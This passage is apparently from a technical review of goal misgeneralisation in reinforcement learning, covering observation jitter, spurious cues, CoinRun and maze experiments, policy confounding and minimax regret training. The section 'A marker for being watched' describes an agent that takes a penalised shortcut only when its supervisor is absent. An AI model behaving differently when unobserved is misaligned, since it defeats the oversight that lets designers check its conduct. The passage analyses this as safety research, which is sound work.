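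Kaushik and colleagues also argue that the imperfect features a deep network learns from limited data act like observation noise. If so, $t$ depends partly on the agent. An agent that has not yet learned to recognise an arch in a camera image has a large $t$ even with a perfect camera, and a jittered light will be useful to it until its vision improves.

### Copies and repeated looks

Suppose the marker occupies eight channels and the trainer jitters each one independently with $s = 1$. The model can average the channels, which reduces the variance of the jitter to 1/8. Putting $s = 1/8$ and $t = 0.25$ into the formulas gives weights of 0.31 on the true cue and 0.62 on the copies together. The output with a reversed marker is then about −0.31, so the extra copies have undone the effect of the jitter. The two weights are equal when there are $s/t$ copies, which is four here.

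If a cue appears in several channels and each gets its own random draw, an agent can reduce the jitter by averaging the channels. Giving them all the same draw prevents this, because averaging identical errors does not reduce them. This matters for encodings like Cheese on a Dish, where six channels show the same dish, and for ordinary colour images, where a white lamp appears in all three colour planes. The same problem arises with a stack of recent frames if each frame gets its own draw.

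Duplicating a marker increases its total weight even without added noise. Song and colleagues point out that when many linear solutions fit the data equally well, gradient descent from zero weights finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. With one clean true cue and six clean copies of a marker, that solution gives each input a weight of 1/7, so the marker gets 6/7 of the total. In their linear control experiments, the generalisation gap grew roughly as the square root of the number of changeable dimensions in the observation. By default, the observation had 1,000 changeable dimensions and 100 stable ones.

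An agent with memory can average over time instead of across channels. Suppose the light gets fresh jitter at every step, while the arch is hard to make out for a reason that lasts the whole episode, such as a bad viewing angle. After $n$ steps, the variance of the averaged light signal is $s/n$, but the arch is no clearer. After eight steps, the agent is in the same position as one with eight copies of the light. If the noise on the arch is also fresh at every step, both variances shrink by the same factor, and the ratio between the weights stays at four to one.

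A draw that lasts the whole episode leaves nothing to average away.

### What a redraw removes

The linear example can only describe learners that add up weighted inputs. Information theory gives a limit that holds for any learner. The mutual information between two variables measures, in bits, how much one reveals about the other. If four doors are equally likely to be the arched one, a light that is always on the arch carries 2 bits about which door it is. Write $D$ for the arched door, $M$ for the clean marker channel and $\tilde{M}$ for the jittered one. The code computes $\tilde{M}$ from $M$ and random numbers that have nothing to do with $D$, so the data-processing inequality applies:

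$$I(D; \tilde{M}) \le I(D; M).$$

Processing can lose information about the arched door but never add any. How much it loses depends on the operator.

| Jitter on the marker channel, one draw per episode | Bits left about the arched door |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Brightness scaling that never reaches zero | 2 |
| Light switched off in half of the episodes | 1 |
| Redraw among the four doors in half of the episodes | 0.45 |
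| Redraw in nine-tenths of the episodes | 0.02 |
| Redraw in every episode | 0 |

Gaussian noise of any finite strength leaves some information about the arch in $\tilde{M}$. Only a redraw in every episode removes all of it, because $\tilde{M}$ then does not depend on the arch.

Redrawing a channel removes information only from that channel. If a second channel $M_2$ also shows the light, then $I(D; \tilde{M}, M_2) = I(D; M_2)$, which is still 2 bits. To remove the information the marker reveals, the trainer has to redraw every channel that carries it, including less obvious ones such as a reflection on the floor or an old frame in memory.

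Redrawing a channel also differs from blanking it throughout training. A weight on a channel that is always zero never affects the output, so gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value (unless training also shrinks all weights). If the channel becomes nonzero after training, that random weight affects the output. Redrawing the channel during training adds random variation to the output, which raises the error until the weight goes to zero.

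A finite number of random draws can still leave an accidental link. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) makes this point about background inputs that are independent of the label by design, since their average product with the label is rarely exactly zero in a sample of $n$ examples. In 100 episodes with a redraw, the light lands on the arched door 25 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3, so 33 hits would not be unusual. New draws in later episodes average out such a link, but it stays in the data if the trainer alters a fixed set of recordings once and reuses them.

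### What a network does with what is left

The information limit restricts what a learner could use but doesn't determine what it will use. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) ran an experiment that separates the two in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*. They trained an image classifier on 32×32-pixel photographs of cats and dogs. In some of the training images, they added a row of random values to one colour channel, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. In one condition, they shifted only this row by up to two pixels, redrawing the shift on each pass through the data. The test images had no added row.

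In two of the three layouts, the shifted row always stayed in its own half of the image, so its position still identified the class as reliably as before, yet test accuracy improved. In the third layout, the two rows started next to each other in the middle of the image, so shifting made their positions overlap. Accuracy then stayed about the same regardless of what share of the training images had the row.

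This is close to channel jitter, because it perturbs a planted marker and leaves every other pixel unchanged. However, the task is image classification, and the experiment tests only the case where the marker is missing, which is the easier test in the linear example too. Shen and colleagues conclude that the shift weakened the spurious feature by making it harder to learn, but did not eliminate it. They give a rough calculation, not a full proof, that a network learns a spurious feature faster the more often it occurs in one class than in the other. Spreading the row over five positions makes each position rarer, which plausibly slows that learning enough for the network to learn about cats and dogs first.

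*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) has a related theorem that is less encouraging about removing markers. It considers images with two genuine features per class, where plain training learns only one of them. Augmentation that sometimes weakens one feature makes the network learn both. If the light takes the place of one of those features, channel dropout should teach the agent about the arch in addition to the light.

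The linear example is labelled as linear because non-linear networks can behave differently. Shen and colleagues prove that non-linear networks can memorise noise in conditions where linear models would not, so augmentation helps them in a wider range of cases. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes linear models as useful for understanding spurious cues, but cites recent work suggesting that robustness methods depend on how networks learn their features.

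### Cues that coincide in every level

Suppose the arched door is in the north wall on every training level. Two designers each train an agent on these levels. One rewards the agent for the arched door and the other for the north door. Since these are always the same door, both designers give rewards on the same steps. Jitter produces an observation from the state and some random numbers, and it doesn't change the reward. Both training runs therefore generate observations, actions and rewards with the same probabilities, so any training algorithm will produce the same kind of agent for both. On a new level with the arch in the south wall, that agent can't satisfy both designers.

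No amount of colour change or noise solves this problem. Recolouring the doors leaves both policies as good as before. Noise on the arch channel makes matters worse, because it gives the agent a reason to go north instead. Noise on the wall channel makes it harder to reach any door.

As with the light and the arch, the algorithm doesn't learn from the data which cue is spurious, and adding jitter doesn't change that. Jitter works on the marker channel because the trainer already knows that the light is the wrong cue and can perturb it without perturbing the arch. Position, like the corner in the cheese maze, has no separate channel to perturb.

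*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out, for a linear model with a target of ±1, that robust and spurious features play a similar role in the training data, so a model that sees only those data cannot tell them apart. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) treats augmentation as an intervention on how the inputs arise, and proves for a linear model that it reduces the bias from a hidden common cause if and only if it perturbs the inputs along spurious features. Choosing such a perturbation may require domain knowledge. The theorem also suggests that augmentation that leaves the outcome unchanged should at least not worsen the causal estimate, so the paper recommends using it generously. This would apply to jitter on the light but not to noise on the arch channel.

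A result about learned representations depends on the trainer's choice in the same way. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) divides the factors behind an image into content, which augmentation leaves unchanged, and style, which it may change. The aim is a representation that holds all of the content and nothing else. By this definition, an unperturbed marker counts as content, and so does the arch's position in the north wall, however much the trainer varies the colours.

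The trainer can separate the arch from the north by rotating the whole picture by a random quarter turn and rotating the agent's movements to match. The arch then sometimes appears in the west, and stepping west leads to it. But this goes beyond jitter because it changes what the agent's actions do as well as what it observes, which makes it a new level from the agent's side.

The more general remedy is to vary the situations themselves. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) gives conditions under which this is enough in a linear model. The training data come from several environments in which the spurious features behave differently, and the predictor must be calibrated in each, meaning that its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. If there are about as many environments as features, and the environments differ enough from one another, every such predictor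 gives the spurious features zero weight. For a reward-driven agent, the levels that separate the cues must also be common enough to affect training (see the theorem on rare distinguishing levels).

### The cost of perturbing a useful channel

The data-processing inequality applies to useful channels too. If jitter destroys the information about a wall's position in one channel, no later layer of the network can recover it from that channel. The agent can then rely only on other channels, memory, or what was typical in training.

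Kaushik and colleagues measured how noise affects accuracy in text classification. They took film reviews in which people had marked the words that decide whether the review is positive, and replaced either those words or the remaining ones with noise. A simple classifier trained on the original reviews scored 87.8% on other film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp reviews of businesses. Training with noise in place of the deciding words lowered accuracy by about 11% on films and 28.7% on Yelp. Training with noise in place of the other, supposedly irrelevant words lowered accuracy on films nearly as much, by about 10%, but raised it by 1.5% on Yelp.

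The second task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the language model BERT. Adding noise to the words that people had not marked lowered accuracy by 6.2% on familiar data and by 2.3% to 5.5% on other datasets, so the unmarked words evidently held information the model needed.

Even a pure marker can be worth keeping. In the linear example with $t = 0.25$ and Gaussian noise, a model that uses only the true cue gets the sign wrong about 2.3% of the time. If the lamp is still above the right door in 99% of cases after training, following the lamp is the better policy on average, and jitter makes the agent worse. Jitter is justified if we expect the link to break often, or if the rare failures do much more harm than the others.

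Consistency losses, such as the penalties in DrAC, may themselves reduce performance. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to classify handwritten digits in four orientations. Augmentation alone gave an accuracy of 94.0%. Adding a penalty for differences between the outputs for the original and rotated images lowered it to 87.9%. For horizontal shifts, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 93.1%. They attribute the drop to the networks becoming less sensitive to all changes in the input, not just the chosen transformation. An agent that ignored the movement of both lights and walls would satisfy the penalty but collide with walls. However, rotating a digit changes the whole image, so a penalty that applies only to a separate marker channel may well do less damage.

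### Outside the trained range

Training evaluates a policy only on the observations that occur during training. Suppose the code always redraws the light onto exactly one of the four door cells. An agent could learn to ignore the light in these observations but behave arbitrarily when a floor cell is lit, when two doors are lit, or when the light is five times as bright. Its return in training would be perfect, so training would not favor an agent that ignores every light over this one.

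The linear model partly hides this problem, because a weight of zero means ignoring the marker at every value. With a small nonzero weight, a strong enough marker can still make the answer wrong. With $s = 1$ and $t = 0.25$, the marker's weight was 0.17, and the answer stayed right when the marker was reversed. If the reversed marker is also five times as strong, the output becomes $0.67 - 0.83$, or about −0.17, and the answer is wrong again.

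Moskalev and colleagues examined their digit classifiers for this kind of shallow invariance, comparing augmentation with weight-tying, in which the network's design forces it to treat all orientations alike. The accuracies were almost the same, at 94.0% and 94.6%. They then checked whether each network relied on the same pixels for a rotated image as for the original, after undoing the rotation. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, weight-tying scored 1.00 and augmentation 0.17. The augmented networks had learned a separate set of features for each orientation, and their invariance deteriorated quickly as the input images became less like the training data.

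*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) tested digit classifiers on several unfamiliar datasets and found that invariance learned from augmentation carried over to some degree. Networks with built-in invariance did better, but the difference was small compared with the gap between either kind and an untrained network. The paper still suggests building in invariance where it is critical and unfamiliar data are likely. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021), however, reports that models trained with augmentation fail to generalise to objects held out of training. This evidence concerns image classifiers and mostly geometric changes, so it doesn't settle how far an agent's invariance to a jittered light would extend. But it does mean that good performance within the jittered range is weak evidence about performance outside it.

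If a marker has its own channel, the trainer can easily build in invariance by deleting that channel, both in training and afterwards. The agent then ignores the light at any position and brightness, and no noise slows down learning. Jitter is worth the slower learning mainly when the marker's channels cannot be deleted because they also carry things the agent needs to see. With a lamp in a camera image, for example, the trainer must find a perturbation that disturbs the lamp but leaves the arch readable.

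## Experiments that reveal which cue an agent has learned

When cues coincide during training, an agent earns the same return whichever one it follows, so experimenters separate the cues after training to find out which one it learned. Most published experiments of this kind don't use jitter, so they provide evidence about the failure that jitter should prevent, but only indirect evidence about whether jitter works.

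### Coins, corners and keys

The best known of these tests is the coin experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. In the tests, they moved it to a random reachable spot, and the agent generally ignored it.

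They then trained agents on mixtures of levels, some of which had the coin in a random place. Goal generalisation improved greatly when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and a larger share helped further, though they don't claim that the failure disappeared. Their baseline was a policy that can't see the coin, since such a policy will still sometimes run into it by accident. Even agents that had never trained with a displaced coin missed it less often than this baseline, so the coin seems to have had a little influence on them.

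The 2% result suggests that a small amount of contrary experience can change which cue an agent learns, and jitter relies on the same effect. But jitter could not have replaced moving the real coin, as Langosco and colleagues did. If the trainer moved only the picture of the coin, an agent that went to the picture would find nothing there, so training would teach it to ignore coins. The trainer also could not jitter the spurious cue in CoinRun, because that cue is a direction and has no observation channel of its own.

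A similar experiment in a maze gave a less encouraging result. The cheese was in the upper right corner during training, and agents later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is probably because going to the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese, so the habit adds only a few steps. By the same reasoning, jitter that shifts a light by a cell or two would do little to stop an agent from following the light.

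In a third game, agents needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. At test time, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Some even tried to reach the keys on the inventory display in the corner of the screen. The agents do need keys, so keys are not a marker, and jitter on the key channel would make the chests harder to open.

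Langosco and colleagues also compared the two networks that PPO trains. They showed the value network 950 CoinRun images with and without a coin. Its estimate rose towards the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. Then they made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent walked through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. So the policy had learned to go right, although the value network had learned to rate the wall highly. An experimenter who checks only whether the value network relies on a marker could therefore miss what the policy does.

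### Colour, shape and the three colour planes

In another of their mazes, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The agent appeared to have learned the goal's colour rather than its shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result with over 1,000 agents and more than 10 million test episodes. They first found problems with the original environment. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent, so each square in the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the line invisible about half of the time, but the gem only about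 20% of the time, so in many trials the agent had no red line to choose. The two yellows also differed slightly, and the red line contained a few yellow pixels.

They built a simpler maze to remove these differences. It was always 5 × 5 squares, had no dead ends, and used pure colours, with each colour plane either fully on or fully off. Reaching either object ended the test episode. A training run took about 40 minutes of GPU time, down from 40 hours, which made it practical to train 100 agents per condition with only the random seed changed. The seed sets the network's starting weights and the training levels.

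Each agent then played the same 1,000 unseen levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded which object it reached first and measured its competence by mean episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps and a random one about 96. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object on the way about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted it as a full preference when an agent reached one object first in 80% of episodes.

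Most agents again went to the yellow gem when the alternative was a red line, though several had no preference. When the alternative was a green line, many agents chose the line. With a blue line, some lost competence. A fixed preference for colour over shape doesn't explain why green and red lines gave different results, but the colour planes do:

| Object on a black background | Red plane | Green plane | Blue plane |
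|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible | Dark |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Dark |
| Red line | Visible | Dark | Dark |
| Green line | Dark | Visible | Dark |
| Blue line | Dark | Dark | Visible |

An agent can find a yellow line through the red plane, the green plane or both, and training return is the same in each case. If it uses only the green plane, it can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. If it uses only the red plane, it can see both objects, and it may choose the line because its shape matches the training target. An apparent preference for colour or shape can therefore come from an arbitrary choice of plane.

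To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, because the original wall and floor textures favour some colours over others. When these agents had to choose between a green line and a red line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. This choice shows which colour plane an agent relies on. A regression of the gem-or-red-line preference on the choice between lines gave an $R^2$ of 0.56, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation in that preference between agents.

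One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour. Another 100 agents were trained on a red line against a black background, where the goal appears only in the red channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralisation in that case, but the agents still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, which they say they can't explain.

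They also looked for rare results among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which is visible in all three planes. Each agent took 11 tests with different pairs of objects. Exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than a random agent whenever both lines were a single pure colour. A search through this many results will find some oddities by chance, and they say one slight oddity on their list is probably a statistical artefact. The agent that preferred the gem is harder to dismiss, because it was competent and differed sharply from the other 511 over 1,000 levels. A test of jitter on five or ten seeds would probably miss such an agent.

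None of these agents trained with colour jitter, so we can only infer its effect here. Suppose the trainer shuffled the three colour planes at random in each episode. Yellow fills two of the three planes, so an agent that used only one plane would not see the yellow goal line in a third of episodes. If it then wandered at random, its mean episode length would rise from 4 steps to about 35, so training would favour using all the planes. Mild hue jitter would have much less effect, because yellow lies 60 degrees from both red and green on the colour wheel, and a smaller shift leaves some of the line in both the red and green planes.

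Such jitter should reduce the differences between seeds and the loss of competence with a blue line, but it probably wouldn't make the agents seek lines. The training mazes contain no gems, so an agent that walks to any bright object loses no reward. More agents would probably have no preference between the red line and the yellow gem. Even this prediction is uncertain, because the split among the agents trained on a red line is unexplained.

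Some evidence suggests that colour randomisation makes agents less sensitive to colour. In *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020), an agent trained to catch a ball in a cup, using random crops, had a generalisation gap of 84.2% when the floor texture changed. Adding random convolution cut the gap to 1.7%. The experiment had no planted marker, and the floor texture was irrelevant to the task.

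Random convolution can remove information the agent needs when colour is the true cue. Lee and colleagues say it would fail if good and bad objects had the same shape and differed only in colour. Matching coloured keys to doors should still work, because objects of the same colour still match after the randomisation. The researchers also tested a task where colour identified the goal object, and their agent did well on new backgrounds. They suggest that it could use other factors, such as location, because the map never changed. The agent may therefore have passed the test by using an unintended cue.

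### Cues that change with progress

The scoreboard in *Sonic the Hedgehog* is a cue that was already in the game, not one added for an experiment. Song and colleagues found it with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which indicate progress too because they move backwards as the character runs forwards. Covering the scoreboard raised test reward by only about 10%, perhaps partly because these other cues remained.

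Their controlled experiments are closer to jitter, because they changed only the observations, not the task's dynamics. One set used standard control tasks and split the observations into stable and changeable parts, as in their linear control problem, with 30 stable numbers and 100 changeable ones. Agents trained with PPO on ten levels improved noticeably on unseen levels in some tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but not in others, so ten versions of the changeable numbers were evidently not always enough to make an agent ignore them.

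Another experiment, by Song and colleagues, suggests why. They hid the stable part, so a network could succeed only by learning each level's version separately. In a linear control task, a small convolutional network learned 30 levels but not 50. The IMPALA network learned two levels but not five, and a larger version couldn't learn even two, despite having the most parameters. The larger networks also generalised better in related experiments where the stable part was visible.

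This suggests that if jitter comes from a fixed list of perturbed observations, some networks may learn every item on the list and keep using the cue, though Song and colleagues didn't test this. Drawing new random values throughout training avoids the problem. The analogy is imperfect because the changeable numbers still contained information about the state on each level, whereas a redraw removes that information.

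Network design also affects generalization when observations are not perturbed. Song and colleagues trained 15 other architectures and one of their usual networks on 100 CoinRun levels. Most reached the maximum score of 10 in training, yet scores on unseen levels ranged from about 2.5 to 6.5. Unseen CoinRun levels have new layouts as well as new backgrounds, so only part of this difference can come from spurious cues.

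### Correlations that the agent creates

An agent can also create a spurious cue through its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. In their main example, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and then walks to one of two goals. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal of the matching colour, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for each step. The signal is visible only at the start, but the agent can remember it.

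At first, the agent has to remember the signal to choose correctly. After some training, it always takes the upper track after a green signal and the lower track after a purple one. Its position then shows what the signal was, so it can forget the signal without losing reward. To test this, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that makes the agent slip from one track to the other. The return of PPO agents on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as the agents settled on their usual paths.

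DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, kept performing optimally in this maze and two others. Its store of 100,000 steps still held experience from earlier, when its behaviour was less settled. When Suau and colleagues cut the store to 10,000 steps, the agent failed on the ice too, unless it kept taking random actions 10% of the time.

They also tested noise with PPO by replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. This prevented the decline in the icy maze but was not enough in Key2Door, where the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. Noise on actions takes the agent to places it would otherwise never visit, whereas noise on observations leaves it on its usual path.

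Jitter could do harm in the third environment. The agent's observation has eight binary entries, seven for the column and one for the row. Its best route never enters the bottom row, so it learns to ignore the row entry, and it fails when a diversion sends it into that row. Randomizing the row entry would reinforce this habit. The remedy is to make the agent visit the bottom row during training.

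Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that a detail of the training algorithm affects how strongly these habits form. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO weight each action in an update, either by its expected return $Q$ or by its advantage, which is $Q$ minus the average value of the situation. Suppose the network has stopped distinguishing some states, for example standing near the door with the key and without it. Suau shows that the advantage is then

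$$A = (1 - P)\,(Q - \tilde{Q}),$$

where $P$ is the probability of this exact state and action among all those the network now treats as the same, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the average return of the others. The advantage therefore shrinks for common cases and grows for rare ones.

In his version of Key2Door, the agent's observation includes whether it has the key. When it acts at random, it has the key on 83.2% of its visits to the cell next to the door. Moving right from there earns 1 with the key and 0 without it, so weighting by $Q$ gives the visits without the key no influence on the update. The advantages are 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it, so weighting by advantage makes each of the rarer visits without the key count more than twice as much, and these visits discourage the agent from moving right without the key. When the agent chooses the best action 90% of the time, the advantages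 are 0.006 and −0.994.

In experiments with ten seeds in each of the same three environments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well when forced off their usual paths, and agents trained on $Q$ did badly. Suau suggests that the earlier PPO agents failed because most implementations normalise the advantages in each batch. Normalisation gives the advantages in every batch the same spread, so a batch of routine steps has as much influence as one containing a surprise. Turning normalisation on removed the benefit. Larger batches helped the agents trained on $Q$ in two of the environments but had little effect in the icy maze. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks.

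The same arithmetic applies to a light that is rarely misplaced, although Suau didn't study that case. If jitter moves the light to a random one of four doors in 4% of episodes, an agent that follows it goes to a wrong door in 3%. Its average return is 0.97, ignoring discounting, so following the light has an advantage of −0.97 in the misleading episodes and 0.03 in the others. Multiplying the size of each advantage by how often it occurs gives about 0.029 in both cases, so the few misleading episodes have as much total weight as all the others. If raw returns were used instead, the misleading episodes would have no weight. Whether rare jitter works may thus depend on settings seemingly unrelated to observations, such as whether training uses advantages or raw returns.

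### Shortcuts in simplified Atari games

Researchers can test agents that others trained for ordinary benchmarks, such as Atari games. In Pong, the opponent's paddle moves up or down with the ball, so its height indicates the ball's height. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that agents learn to use the position of the opponent's paddle to return the ball, and that they score lower when that paddle is hidden or moves differently. Saliency maps had not revealed this because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

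Delfosse and colleagues changed the games by overwriting values in the emulator's memory. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. In a version of Freeway, a game about crossing a road, all the cars have stopped. Another moves the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels. They tested agents trained with several algorithms on about 30 such variations of 17 games, and every type of agent scored lower overall.

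They also recruited about 130 people to play 15 of the games, each with one variation. The participants practised on the original game for 10 to 15 minutes before the evaluation. Their scores rose on 13 of the 15 variations and fell on two, more clearly on a version of Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. Even IMPALA, here trained as a complete agent and not just used as a network design, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15. It is therefore hard to attribute the agents' failures to the variations being more difficult than the original games.

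However, a lower score doesn't show which cue an agent used. An agent that fails among stopped cars may have relied on a shortcut, or it may never have learned how to act when nothing moves. Delfosse and colleagues treat both as misalignment, but jitter on a marker could help only with the shortcut. The Pong experiment is more informative because the experimenters identified the cue and then changed it.

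They also tested agents that receive a list or map of objects, with properties such as position and colour, instead of raw pixels. These agents coped well with changed colours, but most changes to the rules still made them fail. Separating the ball from the opponent's paddle in the input doesn't stop the agent from using the paddle, but it would make a test of jitter easy to build. A trainer could randomise the opponent's reported height during training, leave the ball alone, then check whether the agent still returns the ball against a motionless opponent. An agent trained this way might win by less, because the opponent's true position helps somewhat with aiming shots.

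### A marker for being watched

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments that Leike and colleagues published in 2017, contains an early example of a cue for supervision. The agent has to reach a goal, and the shortest route crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. The designers want the agent to take the longer route either way, so they score its behaviour separately and count the penalty whenever it crosses the tile, supervised or not.

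An agent that maximises reward takes the shortcut when the supervisor is absent. Unlike the light over a door, the supervisor cue reliably predicts reward, so the agent has made no mistake in terms of reward. The reward does not match what the designers want.

Jitter could still change the behaviour by making the cue unreliable. Suppose the trainer replaces the supervisor reading with a random one in a fraction $q$ of episodes. When the reading is "absent", the supervisor is actually present with probability $q/2$. If the penalty is $F$ and the shortcut saves $k$ points, the shortcut is then worthwhile only when $k > qF/2$. With a penalty of 30 and a saving of 3, the longer route is better for either reading once $q$ exceeds 0.2. If the penalty were below 6 and the reading completely random, the agent would do better to take the shortcut every time. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation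 assumes that the agent has no other sign of the supervisor. The same problem arises in experiments on cues in prompts, because a language model may have many such signs.

### The closest test of jitter on a planted cue

A direct test would plant a marker in training, randomly perturb only the marker's channel, and then move or reverse the marker. A non-exhaustive search found no such experiment. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) came closest. It used planted correlations and included two methods that add noise to the agent's input.

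The eight tasks run in simulators for driving and robot arms. In Brightness, traffic is heavy by day and light at night during training, but this correlation breaks in the test. In Door, the position of the handle is correlated with the position of the door. The agents receive a short list of numbers instead of images, and all the methods build on SAC. Two of the comparison methods add Gaussian or uniform noise to the states. The table shows test reward after the correlation changes, scaled so that 1 is the reward of plain SAC under training conditions.

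| Task | Plain SAC | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 1.03 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

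Plain SAC scored 0.40 averaged over the eight tasks, compared with 0.31 with Gaussian noise and 0.32 with uniform noise. In the few cases where noise did better, the difference was well within the spread of the results. Ding and colleagues call it surprising that methods designed for robustness often did worse than no protection.

This is evidence against adding noise to everything, but it leaves jitter on the marker alone untested. The linear example suggests why jittering only the marker could have a different effect. If the trainer adds the same noise to the true cue and the marker, the marker is still cleaner, so a reversed marker gives the wrong answer at any noise level. The noise methods did help with the problem they were designed for. On Lift, an agent trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 scored 0.96 when tested with the same noise, while plain SAC scored 0.77.

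The last column is Ding and colleagues' own method. It picks one number in a stored state at random and replaces it with the value from another stored state, chosen to differ in that number but be similar in the rest. This resembles a redraw and doesn't require the trainer to know which number is the spurious cue. Unlike jitter, which leaves the next state and reward unchanged, the method then uses a learned model to predict new ones for the altered state.

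One ablation removed this model and kept the original next state and reward, which is close to a redraw applied during updates. It scored about 0.41 on Behavior and 0.89 on Crossing, above plain SAC's 0.13 and 0.81 but below the full method. The spread on Behavior was large, at 0.28, and the gain on Crossing was smaller than the spread. In both tasks the correlation links two things that matter for driving, so a swap can change which action is right. Keeping the old outcome would then teach the agent something false. A pure marker doesn't have this problem, so jitter might do better there.

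The full method worked when it altered between 20% and 70% of the data. At 1% it gave no protection, and above 80% the agents did badly under training conditions too.

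## Experiments that change the training situations

A trainer can change the training situations rather than the agent's observations, by adding levels where following the cue does not lead to the goal, such as door levels where the lamp really hangs over a square door. Langosco and colleagues found that behaviour in CoinRun changed greatly when 2% of training levels separated the cue from the goal, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the share needed varies widely. They also tested training methods that find such levels when they are rare and repeat them.

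### Why a small share can fail

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the problem with four numbers. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels that the agent meets afterwards. All returns lie between 0 and 1. In each distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best true return. Training may stop within $\varepsilon$ of the best return.

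Theorem 1 makes precise their result on rare distinguishing levels. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that pursues the proxy goal optimally after training and satisfies both

$$V(\pi; \text{train}) \ge V^*(\text{train}) - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V(\pi; \text{deploy}) < V^*(\text{deploy}) - \beta C,$$

where $V$ is the expected true return and $V^*$ is the best possible one. The proof constructs the policy. It pursues the proxy in every level and, in distinguishing levels, does so in one of the ways that cost more than $C$. It loses nothing in the other training levels and at most 1 in the distinguishing ones, so its total training loss is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 afterwards.

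### Training against the worst levels

Ordinary training averages over levels, so rare levels count for little. The alternative uses regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the policy's return there. An agent that follows the light has zero regret in an ordinary door level. If the light is over a wrong door, the agent's regret is the full return possible in that level.

Minimax regret training is meant to find the policy whose worst expected regret is smallest. The agent trains against an adversary, a program that picks levels where the agent's regret is high. If the agent follows the light, the adversary would pick only levels where the light is misplaced, however rare those levels are in the original training distribution.

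In Theorem 2, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return on any mixture of the same levels. If the policy can observe everything relevant about a level, a single policy can be optimal in all levels, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture the adversary could choose, including the mixture of levels met after training. Conversely, a policy that is near-optimal on every mixture must have near-minimal worst-case regret. An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee in proportion to its error.

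The theorem doesn't require the trainer to know the proxy goal or which levels are distinguishing. But it assumes that the agent can train on those levels with a correct reward, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

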